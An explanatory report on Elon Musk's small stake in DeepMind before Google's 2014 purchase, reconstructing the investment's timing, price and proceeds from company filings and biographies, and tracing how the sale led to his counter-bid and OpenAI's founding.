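# Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014

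## What was DeepMind, and how did Musk come to invest in it?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, bought a small stake in its early years and held it until Google bought the company in January 2014. By most accounts, he decided to invest after Hassabis told him over lunch at SpaceX that intelligent machines might one day destroy humanity. Musk has since said that he invested to keep an eye on AI, not to earn a return. People still discuss the stake because Musk later tried and failed to stop the sale to Google, then co-founded OpenAI as a rival in late 2015.

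Hassabis was 34 when the company began. He had been one of the world's best junior chess players, designed video games and run a games studio that closed, then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, a New Zealander, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, or machines far more capable than people. Suleyman came from outside science. He had co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on policy for the mayor of London. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, has run Google DeepMind since August 2026, while Hassabis has moved from chief executive to chairman, as Sen reported in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

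The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the rivalry over AI, describes the goal as a machine that could do anything the brain could do. Few people were interested in AI in 2010 because half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain. Most computer scientists found talk of AGI a little embarrassing.

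DeepMind had no product or revenue, and no plan to have either soon. Its best-known early project was a program that taught itself to play old Atari games such as Breakout and Space Invaders, using only the screen image and the score. The founders cared about it because the same learning method had to work for every game, without instructions specific to any of them, and they saw this as a small first example of general intelligence.

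The founders also thought from the start that AGI could go badly wrong. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. All three founders had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who wrote online about the dangers of machines smarter than people. Metz and colleagues report that the founders believed they were the right people to protect the world from these risks because they understood them. Suleyman saw no contradiction in building a technology they feared, since he thought the goal was to reduce the harms, not to halt the work.

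The problem with that argument is that anyone can make it. Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis came out in March 2026, said at its Council on Foreign Relations launch (*CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*) that every early AI lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity.

### Who was willing to pay for it

A start-up without revenue depends on funding rounds, in which it issues new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. The rounds are called Series A, Series B, Series C and so on, and the price usually rises each time if the company is doing well. Each round also reduces the fraction of the company that earlier shareholders own, because it increases the total number of shares.

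Most of this money comes from venture capital firms, which typically invest out of funds that last about ten years. Within that time, they need a sale or a stock market listing to pay back their own investors. DeepMind was a poor fit because, according to Mallaby, the first AI product was clearly more than a decade away.

Hassabis found little help in London. When he was seeking money for his games studio in the late 1990s, a self-described venture capitalist there bought him a lunch with far too much alcohol and offered him a job as a currency trader. For DeepMind, he sought money in California from Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who ran the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

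Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and knew that Thiel loved chess. According to Metz and colleagues, they met in 2010 at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, where a chessboard stood in the living room. But Mallaby writes that they met at the Singularity conference, a gathering of AI enthusiasts, where Hassabis talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and earned an invitation to pitch at Thiel's house the next day.

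Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million, which Metz and colleagues convert to roughly $2.25 million. Mallaby, speaking in round numbers, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel paid $2 million for half the company, which would value DeepMind at about $4 million. Mallaby called the sum derisively small, but Hassabis had no other offer.

Founders Fund became DeepMind's largest outside shareholder, and Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm and a friend of Musk's, joined the board. The other large backer was Horizons Ventures, through which Solina Chau invested the money of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had turned to funding work on AI risk, has written that he invested in the Series B and C but not the Series A, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

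According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel had given up on investing further by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer reasonably finds "too mainstream" a bizarre view of AI in 2012. At the launch, Mallaby gave the simpler reason that Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was. In Mallaby's retelling, Hassabis replied that this was the biggest invention in human history and asked, "You want me to say what the product is?"

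According to Mallaby, Founders Fund declined to lead the Series C, for which DeepMind had hoped to raise $65 million, but still invested some money. Chau's firm invested more than the founders had first offered it, and the round closed at a little over $25 million.

So Hassabis needed rich people willing to wait, and he had to keep looking for them. According to the Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review* of the same biography, he spent half his time in California trying to raise money, and hated it.

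### The conversation at SpaceX

Musk met Hassabis at a conference organised by Thiel's Founders Fund, which had invested in both SpaceX and DeepMind. They met about two years after Thiel first invested in DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract in TIME from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, dates the conference to 2012. "Elon and I hit it off right away," Hassabis told Isaacson. Hassabis then got a tour of the SpaceX headquarters, and afterwards the two men sat down in the canteen.

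Musk explained that he was building rockets because a settlement on Mars would give humanity a refuge if a war, an asteroid or some other catastrophe struck Earth. Hassabis answered that Musk had left out the danger of artificial intelligence, since machines might surpass people and turn on them. In the best-known version of the story, he added that a superintelligent AI could follow the settlers to Mars. Musk said nothing for some time, then decided that Hassabis might be right. Soon afterwards he bought shares in DeepMind.

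This much is the common stock of the story. The three main tellings differ in the parts that bear on why Musk invested.

| | Isaacson, September 2023 | Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Mallaby at the Council on Foreign Relations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why go to Mars | To preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation | To escape overpopulation and other dangers | To have another planet if anything goes wrong on Earth |
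| Hassabis's reply | Add AI to the list of threats | The plan works only if superintelligent machines do not follow | The AI will build its own rocket and follow |
| Musk's reaction | Silent for almost a minute | Speechless | "Oh", then a long silence |
| What Musk did next | Promptly invested $5 million, to monitor DeepMind | Soon invested, to be closer to the technology | Decided he wanted to do AI too, and tried to buy the company |

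Hassabis's reply matters most. In Isaacson's version, he adds AI to the list of disasters that Musk gives as reasons for going to Mars, which if anything strengthens Musk's argument. In the other two versions he rebuts it, because Mars is no refuge from an AI that can build rockets and follow people there. Someone who accepts that has to do something about AI on Earth, and buying a stake in the company that hopes to build it is at least a start. The investment follows much more naturally from this second reply. That may be because Hassabis really said it, or because people improve a good story as they retell it.

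Mallaby's launch talk differs from the other accounts of what happened afterwards. He goes straight from the silence to Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind and never mentions an investment. But in Isaacson's account, Musk learned of Google's plans only at the end of 2013 and tried to stop them then, a year or more after the 2012 lunch. Mallaby was almost certainly compressing the story for a live audience. His book does include the stake, since both reviews mention it, and Millicosm's *Book Review* calls it small.

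Mallaby also gives Musk a different motive from the one in Isaacson's account, where Musk is worried and wants to keep watch. Mallaby describes a man who wants to win and to be the dominant industrialist of the century, and who hears about a project that might matter more than his own. Musk could easily have come away from one lunch with both feelings. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run and broke it for DeepMind, which fits either motive.

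Hassabis had more than one reason to have lunch with Musk. No account describes the lunch as a pitch, but Hassabis was short of willing investors and had once spent a year working out how to interest a single billionaire. He was now telling another that his life's work had a flaw, which DeepMind happened to be working on. The warning was close to the best sales argument he had, though this doesn't mean he was insincere, since he and his co-founders had held the same view of the danger since 2010, well before Musk was a prospect.

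### Where the story comes from

All three accounts were written a decade or more after the event, and they are less independent than they look because only two people took part in the conversation. Isaacson quotes Hassabis on how the two men got on. He also had long access to Musk, who may have confirmed the rest, but Isaacson does not say who supplied which detail. Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for their history, but do not name a source for the lunch. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for over thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page for *The Infinity Machine*, and also drew on critics and rivals. Those critics could only have passed on what one of the two men had told them about a private talk in a canteen.

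By 2023, both men also had reasons to like the story. It made Hassabis, who was leading Google's AI work, the person who first alerted Musk to the danger. It also gave Musk, who had just announced his own AI company, xAI, a record of concern going back to 2012. Although they were competitors by then, neither had much to gain by correcting the other's account.

Business Insider's *Elon Musk invested in Deep Mind* (2023) introduced an error when it summarized the New York Times article. It says Musk invested "along with Peter Thiel" after the SpaceX tour, but Thiel had first invested two years earlier. Representatives of Musk and DeepMind did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

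The broad outline is still believable. Thiel's fund had money in both companies, which explains how the two men met, and Hassabis's warning matches what DeepMind's founders were saying at the time. The exact words and the timing are less certain. Isaacson writes that Musk invested "promptly", and Metz and colleagues say he did so "soon", but neither account gives the date or the funding round.

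## How much did Musk invest, when, and what did he get back?

Musk put $5 million into DeepMind, according to Isaacson, and owned about 3.1% of the company when Google bought it. The percentage is better documented than the sum, because British companies then had to list their share capital and shareholders in an annual return to Companies House, the public register. DeepMind's 2014 return shows 505,051 of the company's 16,406,358 shares leaving the Elon Musk Revocable Trust on 17 March 2014. The person who sets up a revocable trust can change or cancel it at any time, so these were in practice Musk's own shares.

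News of the sale had come out in late January, seven weeks before that date. Paperwork probably explains the gap, because a British company normally can't register a new owner until the buyer has paid stamp duty on the shares.

Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives the other large holdings. Founders Fund had 4,490,487 shares (27.4%), almost nine times as many as Musk. Hassabis had 3,435,605 (20.9%), Suleyman 867,672 and Legg 736,406. So Musk was a minor shareholder next to Thiel's firm, but he owned more than two-thirds as much of DeepMind as Legg, who had co-founded it. (The article opens by claiming that Thiel's fund owned more than all three founders. That is true of each founder separately, but together they had 5,039,683 shares, which is more than the fund.)

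### Checking the $5 million

Isaacson's round figure of $5 million fits the trust's 505,051 shares very well. At $9.90 a share, $5 million buys 505,050.5 shares, which rounds up to the trust's exact holding. Around that price, a one-cent change moves the number of shares by about 510, so an unrelated share count would match a whole-cent price only about once in 500 tries.

The match only ties the sum invested to the share price. An investment of $2.5 million at $4.95 a share would have bought the same number of shares. We need other evidence of what DeepMind was charging per share to choose between such pairs, and that evidence also helps date the investment.

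### Why 2013 is more likely than 2012

The investment is usually dated to 2012, the year Musk met Hassabis, according to Isaacson. DeepMind's earlier share prices make a 2012 investment hard to accept.

| Round | When DeepMind issued the shares | Price per share | Cost of 505,051 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | December 2010 to February 2011 | £0.5714 | About £289,000 |
| Series B | December 2011 to March 2012 | £3.5237 | About £1.78 million |
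| Musk's purchase | In question | $9.90 (about £6.50) | $5 million (about £3.3 million) |

The Series B is the only round that could have given Musk newly issued shares in 2012. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists share issues on 28 December 2011, 31 January 2012 and 24 February 2012, and another followed on 12 March. At the Series B price, Musk's shares would have cost about $2.8 million. If he had spent $5 million in that round, he would have received roughly 900,000 shares.

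DeepMind then issued no shares for a year. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* next lists four issues in 2013, each with the company's new share capital, which counts every share at its face value of £0.0001. The increase in share capital therefore shows how many shares DeepMind issued each time. For example, share capital was £1,209.7495 after the issue of 28 March, or 12,097,495 shares. By 16 April it was £1,255.5414, so DeepMind had added 457,919 shares.

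| Date of issue | New shares | Value at $9.90 a share | Room for Musk's 505,051? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2013 | 1,515,149 | $15.0 million | Yes |
| 16 April 2013 | 457,919 | $4.5 million | No |
| 14 June 2013 | 536,162 | $5.3 million | Yes, with 31,111 left over |
| 2 December 2013 | 2,414,624 | $23.9 million | Yes |

The issue of 28 March fits best. At $9.90 a share, it comes to $14,999,975, $25 short of $15 million. Musk's holding is within a share or two of a third of the issue, but that follows from the two round sums and shouldn't count as extra evidence.

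The first three issues total 2,509,230 shares, worth $24.8 million at $9.90 each, which is close to the roughly $25 million that Mallaby gives for the whole Series C. At $4.95 a share, they would have raised only about $12.4 million. So DeepMind very probably sold the Series C at $9.90 a share between March and June 2013, and Musk's $5 million was about a fifth of the round.

All of this is inference, since no document says when the trust got its shares. The average price of DeepMind's new shares in 2013 also seems to count against it. They brought in about £5.01 each, or some $7.80 at that year's exchange rates. That is well below $9.90, so DeepMind cannot have sold them all at one price.

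The December issue could account for the difference. It was nearly as large as the other three combined, and if those three sold at $9.90 a share, the December shares must have averaged only about £3.50, close to the Series B price of nearly two years before. Perhaps an earlier investor had a right to buy more shares at the old price, or the issue mixed full-price shares with very cheap ones for staff. The similarity to the Series B price may also be a coincidence. Either way, the low average is a reason to doubt that Musk bought in December, and it does little to weaken the case that he bought in the spring.

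Musk could still have invested in 2012. He could have bought existing shares from another shareholder, which would not show up as a new issue, but this would require a seller with half a million shares and a price that happened to match the next year's round exactly. More plausibly, he could have promised the money in 2012, or even paid it, and received his shares when the Series C closed. People who say that Musk invested in 2012 may be remembering when he agreed to invest.

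The two dates aren't that far apart. Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Hassabis met about two years after Thiel's first investment. DeepMind issued its Series A shares between December 2010 and February 2011, which puts the meeting around the turn of 2012 to 2013. If the two had lunch late in 2012 and DeepMind issued shares the following March, that would fit the filings, and Isaacson's "promptly" would be only a slight exaggeration.

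DeepMind's annual returns for September 2012 and September 2013 could nearly settle when Musk invested, if they include full lists of shareholders. If the trust is missing from the 2012 list but appears in the 2013 one, Musk became a shareholder between those dates. No account of the stake has yet reported what the returns contain.

City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*, published when news of the sale broke, gives an indirect hint about when Musk invested. It names "a trust led by Tesla motor founder Elon Musk" among DeepMind's investors. Someone working from gossip would more likely have named Musk without the trust, so the detail suggests that someone had looked at a list of shareholders. The latest list on the register was the return for September 2013, which DeepMind had filed that October. If the detail came from that return, Musk already held shares by September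 and did not first invest through the December share issue. But the newspaper does not give its source, and DeepMind or one of its investors could have supplied the same detail.

### What the shares were worth to Google

Google has said little about the price. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), reporting for Reuters, got no comment on it. Dawn's *Google buys artificial intelligence startup in UK* (2014) says Google's London office confirmed the purchase but would not give a figure, and cites a reported price of $500 million. The trade news site MrWeb gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. City A.M. gave £400 million, then about $660 million, which is some $260 million more than the low end of MrWeb's range.

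Later accounts give figures near the top of the range. Pulse used $600 million, and *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a Spectator review of Mallaby's biography, gives $650 million.

The simplest way to estimate Musk's proceeds is to assume that Google paid the same amount for every share and multiply the total price by 505,051/16,406,358, the fraction of shares he held.

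| Reported price | Price per share | Musk's estimated proceeds | Multiple of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $24.38 | $12.3 million | 2.5 |
| $500 million | $30.48 | $15.4 million | 3.1 |
| $600 million | $36.57 | $18.5 million | 3.7 |
| $650 million | $39.62 | $20.0 million | 4.0 |

Musk probably made a profit of $7 million to $15 million. If he got his shares on 28 March 2013, he made it in about ten months.

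Musk's shares were about 4.2% of DeepMind when he bought them, counting the shares issued in March 2013, and later issues diluted them to 3.1%. At $9.90 a share, DeepMind was worth about $120 million that March, and even the lowest reported sale price was more than three times that.

According to Knowles's review, Hassabis "netted $136 million from the sale", which is 20.9% of $650 million, the same as his fraction of the shares. Equal payment for every share would produce this match, and would have given Musk's trust about $20 million. The $136 million figure supports both the price and the equal split if it came from Hassabis or the deal documents, but not if someone calculated it by multiplying his fraction of the shares by the $650 million price.

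Staff options are one of several things that could make the real figure differ from the estimate. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and option holders usually get part of the money when a company is sold. The 2014 return lists 900,158 more shares than DeepMind had after the December issue, probably because staff turned options into shares as the sale went through. If so, the estimate already accounts for those options. But Pulse warns that the founders may have had further options. Another million options, cashed out without becoming shares, would cut Musk's $20.0 million to about $18.9 million.

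Musk's payout also depended on the rights attached to his shares. Venture investors often buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything. Most versions make the investor choose between that refund and splitting the proceeds with the other shareholders in proportion to their shares, and at these prices anyone would choose the split. Some versions allow both, in which case Musk would have got somewhat more than the table suggests and Hassabis somewhat less. If Hassabis did receive $136 million, that is evidence against this version. Companies House lists a change to the rights attached to DeepMind's shares, filed on 19 December 2013, about five weeks before news of the sale. The entry's title does not show which shares the change affected, or how.

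The largest uncertainty is what the reported prices include. A buyer that mainly wants a company's researchers often sets aside part of the price for those who stay, and outside investors get none of it. If Google did this, the $650 million could be the full cost of the deal and a lower figure could be what shareholders received, which would put Musk nearer the $12 million end. None of the reports breaks down the price, and neither the reports nor the filings include the amount Musk's trust received.

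## Did the stake let Musk watch or influence DeepMind?

Musk has explained the stake at least three times, always as a way of watching AI develop. In the earliest explanation on record, a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014, he said he was not "trying to make any investment return" but liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on", as Weiss reported the next day in *Elon Musk* (2014). The interviewer had asked about Musk's recent investment in Vicarious, a Californian AI start-up, and Musk brought up DeepMind himself.

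In a video transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, *Artificial Intelligence is scary. Elon Musk explains why*, Musk gave the same reason for both investments. In 2017 he told Vanity Fair that the DeepMind stake "gave me more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", and that AI was speeding up far more than people realised. Scarola's *Elon Musk Invested in an A.I. Company Just to Keep Tabs on It* presented this as new, although Musk had said much the same on television three years earlier.

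The CNBC and Vanity Fair interviews both came after the sale, as did the video if Musk first invested in Vicarious in 2014. None of the accounts of the stake quotes anything he said about his motive while he still held the shares. By June 2014 he had made millions of dollars from a company whose work he was calling dangerous, and saying that he had invested to keep an eye on it put that in a better light.

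Musk's behaviour during the sale is better evidence. Google's price was at least two and a half times what he had paid, which should have pleased an investor who wanted a return, but Musk tried to stop the deal and buy DeepMind instead. This suggests that he didn't invest for the money, but trying to buy the company also suggests that he wanted more than to watch it.

The CNBC interview is also evidence about what was said at the SpaceX lunch. When Kelly Evans, one of the interviewers, suggested escaping to Mars, Musk replied that "the A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly". Two of the three later accounts of the lunch attribute this objection to Hassabis. In the third, Isaacson's, Hassabis only adds AI to a list. Musk was already using the objection in 2014, nine years before the New York Times published its version, which is some reason to prefer the first two accounts to Isaacson's.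 Evans also asked what anyone could do about the danger, and Musk said he didn't know.

### What about 3% of a company gives its owner

Shares can give their owner information, votes and sometimes the power to block a sale. In a private British company, a stake the size of Musk's gives an investor little information or influence unless they negotiate for more.

The law entitles even the smallest shareholder to a company's annual accounts, but Musk would have learned almost nothing about AI from DeepMind's. DeepMind filed its 2012 accounts in October 2013, and Companies House lists them as small-company accounts, a short form that consists mainly of a balance sheet. Investors often ask for extra rights, such as regular reports or meetings with managers. Musk may have had some, but no description of his investment mentions any.

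The directors were the people with regular access to DeepMind, and Companies House does not list Musk among them. All six directors resigned on 24 January 2014, and two people at Google addresses and a London solicitor replaced them.

| Director until 24 January 2014 | Joined the board | Share of DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | 7 December 2010 | 20.9% |
| Luke Nosek | 23 February 2011 | 27.4%, held by Founders Fund |
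| Mustafa Suleyman | 23 December 2011 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 23 December 2011 | 4.5% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 23 December 2011 | About 1% |
| Bart Swanson | 11 June 2013 | Not reported |

Tallinn owned about a third as much of DeepMind as Musk did and shared his worry about AI, yet Tallinn had been a director for two years. If Musk mainly wanted to monitor the company, a board seat was the obvious thing to ask for. Perhaps he asked and DeepMind refused, or perhaps he had no time for board meetings while running Tesla and SpaceX. His friend Nosek was on the board, but directors are supposed to keep a company's business confidential.

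Musk has talked about the pace of progress in general, but no account describes a particular result, document or demonstration that he saw as a shareholder. Only one thing he learned about DeepMind's work clearly changed his mind, and Hassabis told him that over lunch, before he owned any shares.

Musk did not have enough votes to decide anything alone. DeepMind changed its articles of association, the company's rulebook, in December 2013 and again in January 2014. British law requires 75% of the votes for such a change. If every share carried one vote, a change could have passed with almost 97% of the votes even if Musk had opposed it, whereas Founders Fund could have blocked it alone. The filings do not show how anyone voted.

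Musk also could not have held up the sale by refusing to sell his own shares. A buyer whose offer is accepted for more than 90% of a British company's shares can force the remaining holders to sell. Start-ups with venture capital investors usually also have a "drag-along" clause, which lets a smaller majority force the rest to sell. Musk would have needed other shareholders to refuse with him, and the important one was Nosek's firm.

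Musk may have learned of Google's plans to buy DeepMind through his shares. A company has to send a proposed resolution to every shareholder entitled to vote on it, so Musk's trust should have received papers about changes to share rights by the middle of December 2013, if its shares carried votes. Isaacson writes that Musk heard about Google's plans at the end of that year, but doesn't say who told him. However, the papers could have concerned only the new shares that DeepMind issued on 2 December.

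### How Google came to buy DeepMind

Isaacson writes that a few weeks after the SpaceX lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time. The two were old friends, and Musk regularly slept at Page's house when he was in Silicon Valley. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Musk bragged to Page about having invested.

Page repeatedly dismissed the dangers of AI that Musk raised in their late-night conversations. Musk thought machines without safeguards might replace people or wipe them out. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence and even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. If a machine could be conscious, he saw no reason to value its consciousness less than a person's. Musk thought human consciousness was worth preserving for its own sake, and Page called him a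 "specieist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

Musk gave a harsher account of Page's position at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports him saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk was telling the jury that OpenAI existed because of this argument, so he had an interest in making Page sound reckless. Two guests at one of Musk's parties gave Metz and colleagues a milder version, in which Page described a future where humans merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence compete, with the best one winning.

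Isaacson puts the "specieist" remark at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, while Metz and colleagues put it at a party there in July 2015, eighteen months after Google bought DeepMind. If the later date is right, the insult can't explain why Musk opposed the sale. His wider disagreement with Page still could, because it had begun by the time Musk first told Page about DeepMind. Either way, their friendship survived the sale. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a 2025 deposition in which Musk said that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI.

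Page met Hassabis at Musk's birthday party in June 2013. Isaacson places the party in Napa Valley, but Mallaby places it elsewhere. The fullest account of their conversation is in Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay drawn from Hassabis's biography and a documentary, whose author calls the contents mostly gossip. In that account, Page suggested a walk and asked Hassabis why, if his goal was to build AGI rather than a company, he didn't use the resources Google already had.

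Hassabis was sick of fundraising, but he had told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology safe. Then, in late 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, auctioned a company consisting of himself and two students. Google won with a bid of $44 million. According to Huxiu, DeepMind bid $10 million when it had raised only $12 million in total. Metz and colleagues write that after the auction, Hassabis decided he had no choice but to sell.

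They also write that Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. That looks about a year too early for serious offers, though Google may well have shown some interest by then. In the spring of 2013 DeepMind was still selling new shares at a fraction of Google's eventual price, and the founders would have had little reason to do so if they had much larger offers.

Hassabis spoke to Facebook partly to improve his position with Google. Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner and was very enthusiastic about AGI, so Hassabis tested him by bringing up virtual reality and 3D printing. When Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those, Hassabis concluded that he didn't really believe AI was more important, though Zuckerberg may just have been polite. Suleyman reportedly named Musk as a backer to strengthen his position in the negotiations, and Musk's name may have helped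 DeepMind more at this point than his 3% stake did.

DeepMind's founders required any buyer to agree not to use its technology for military purposes and to have an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Nobody credits Musk with these conditions. The founders had worried about the same dangers since before they met him, and Suleyman pushed hardest for the safety board. Google accepted both conditions, while Facebook refused them, although it offered the founders more money.

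Hassabis has since said that the money was less important. "We knew that in some ways we were sort of underselling," he says in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He wanted to reach AGI sooner and thought Google would help, mostly because of its computing power.

### Musk's counter-bid

Page approached Hassabis at Musk's birthday party, and Musk heard of the planned sale about six months later. He and Nosek then tried to raise money to stop it. At a later party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spoke to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, according to Isaacson.

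The only description of Musk's offer is in a Huxiu essay, according to which he proposed that Tesla or SpaceX buy DeepMind and supply the computing power and research money that Hassabis wanted. The essay gives no price, and there is no indication in it of whether Musk would have accepted a safety board or a ban on military work. Such a ban would have been awkward for SpaceX, which was trying to win contracts to launch American military satellites.

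In the same account, Musk objected that something as important and dangerous as AGI should not belong to a commercial company like Google. But Tesla and SpaceX are also commercial companies, so his argument makes sense only if the person in charge matters more than the type of company. On Skype, the person he objected to was Page.

Musk probably did not have the money ready. Isaacson says that Musk and Nosek "tried to put together financing", which they would not have needed to do if they had $650 million available. Tesla had never made an annual profit, but it was worth well over $10 billion on the stock market and could have paid in shares. Its board and DeepMind's investors would have had to agree to that within a few weeks. Founders Fund was an unlikely source of cash because it had already declined to lead DeepMind's Series C, when the whole company was valued at far less.

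No account gives Hassabis's reason for turning Musk down, but his reasons for choosing Google explain much of the decision. Google already owned enormous data centres, while Tesla and SpaceX would have had to build or rent the computing power. Selling to Google also meant an end to fundraising, whereas Musk's plan began with Musk raising several hundred million dollars. Hassabis had found it hard to raise $25 million over the previous three years.

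Nosek's part is harder to understand. His board seat and his firm's shares gave him far more power to obstruct the sale than Musk had, yet it went through. Perhaps his partners preferred Google's money, or perhaps he was willing to help a friend make a rival offer but not to fight the founders over it.

### Was the stake any use?

The best argument that Musk gained real insight is that he was right about how fast AI would advance. He had been warning about rapid progress since 2014. Metz and colleagues report that when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, most researchers had expected that to take another ten years. Being close to DeepMind may have helped Musk see it coming.

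Musk may not have needed shares to be close to DeepMind. Page owned no shares, yet he saw its program play Atari games, and Hassabis had explained his fears to Musk before Musk invested. Hassabis also had good reason to keep talking to a famous billionaire who might put in more money. The stake was also a poor way to monitor the company, since Musk took half a year to notice that his friend was trying to buy it.

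Investing in a company to watch it also helps fund its work. DeepMind's Series C had fallen well short of its target, so the company would have been worse off without Musk's money. If he believed the research was dangerous, helping to fund it was a drawback. But having less money in 2013 might have pushed DeepMind to sell sooner.

DeepMind is not known to have changed any decision because Musk was a shareholder. He gained a formal role only after he no longer held shares, when Page and Hassabis offered him a place on the safety board. In 2018 emails that PC Gamer quotes, his close associate Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, and he answered, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way."

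Musk may have had more effect on Google than on DeepMind. He told Page about DeepMind, and Page first approached Hassabis at Musk's party, so Musk probably helped bring about the sale he then tried to stop. But Google had other ways to find DeepMind. Hinton joined Google after the auction in which DeepMind had bid for his company, and Huxiu says Hassabis came to Page's attention because Hinton thought highly of him. Facebook also wanted DeepMind. With Hassabis ready to sell and Google buying AI researchers at almost any price, Musk most likely brought the deal forward by months.

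## Did Google's purchase of DeepMind lead Musk to found OpenAI?

The sale gave Musk a reason to want a rival to Google, but it was Sam Altman who proposed one sixteen months later. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. He and Musk launched OpenAI as a non-profit lab on 11 December 2015 with the engineer Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers.

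Musk has explained why he founded OpenAI in two lawsuits, on the witness stand and in a magazine interview. His emails released in the litigation are better evidence, because he wrote them before he was trying to win a lawsuit.

### Musk's argument

Musk's *Complaint* (2024), filed that February against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court, gives the fullest version of this account. It claims that AGI may be the greatest threat humanity faces, and that buying DeepMind put Google at the front of the race to build it. Musk thought a closed, profit-seeking company was an especially dangerous owner, and Page, who ran Google, wasn't worried. Once Google had AGI, hardly anyone would be able to compete with it. Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind, held dinners about how to counter Google and asked President Obama for regulation, without success. The remaining option was to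 catch up with Google through a non-profit lab that shared its work.

Musk testified on 28 April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, suggests he was roughly right about the computers. In the email, from July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI systems. He estimated that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He also wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. These are a competitor's guesses, but if they are roughly right, Google gave DeepMind computing power that DeepMind could hardly have afforded alone.

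"All the talent" is an exaggeration. Facebook had offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, and in November 2015 Musk worried about looking hopeless next to "what Google or Facebook are spending". The complaint also cites AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, as one of DeepMind's "initial developments". AlphaZero can't have been a reason for founding OpenAI, because DeepMind unveiled it in December 2017, two years after OpenAI's launch.

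The argument also depends on two labs being safer than one. Brockman gave a reason to think so in March 2016, in answers for a Wired article that Musk approved. He wrote that if many AI systems had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But a second lab may simply make the first one hurry.

Musk had heard a related objection three weeks after the launch, when a correspondent whose name is redacted wrote to him that giving AI away would not make it safe and might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". He later sued OpenAI, partly for keeping its technology secret.

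### How the story changed

Musk sued again in August 2024, this time in federal court. The background section of his second *Complaint* (2024) shortens the DeepMind story to a few paragraphs and drops Page's insult and the safety board. But at the trial Musk brought up the insult again, testifying that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

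| Musk's account | What worried him about Google | Where the idea for OpenAI came from |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, first lawsuit | It had bought DeepMind, and Page dismissed the danger | Altman approached him with a proposal |
| August 2024, second lawsuit | It had bought DeepMind and was a giant private company | Altman "sold" him the idea to get his money |
| April 2026, testimony | Page put AI before people, and Google had the money, computers and talent | He asked what the opposite of Google would be |
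| July 2026, The Economist | It had "more or less a monopoly on AI" | He "created OpenAI" as a counterweight |

Google is the threat in every version, but Altman's role changes with what Musk needed to show. The first lawsuit was mainly about a broken agreement, so Musk had to show that Altman had made one with him. The second alleged fraud, which is easier to argue if Altman talked Musk into the project. By the time of the interview, Musk had lost in court and could take the credit for OpenAI himself.

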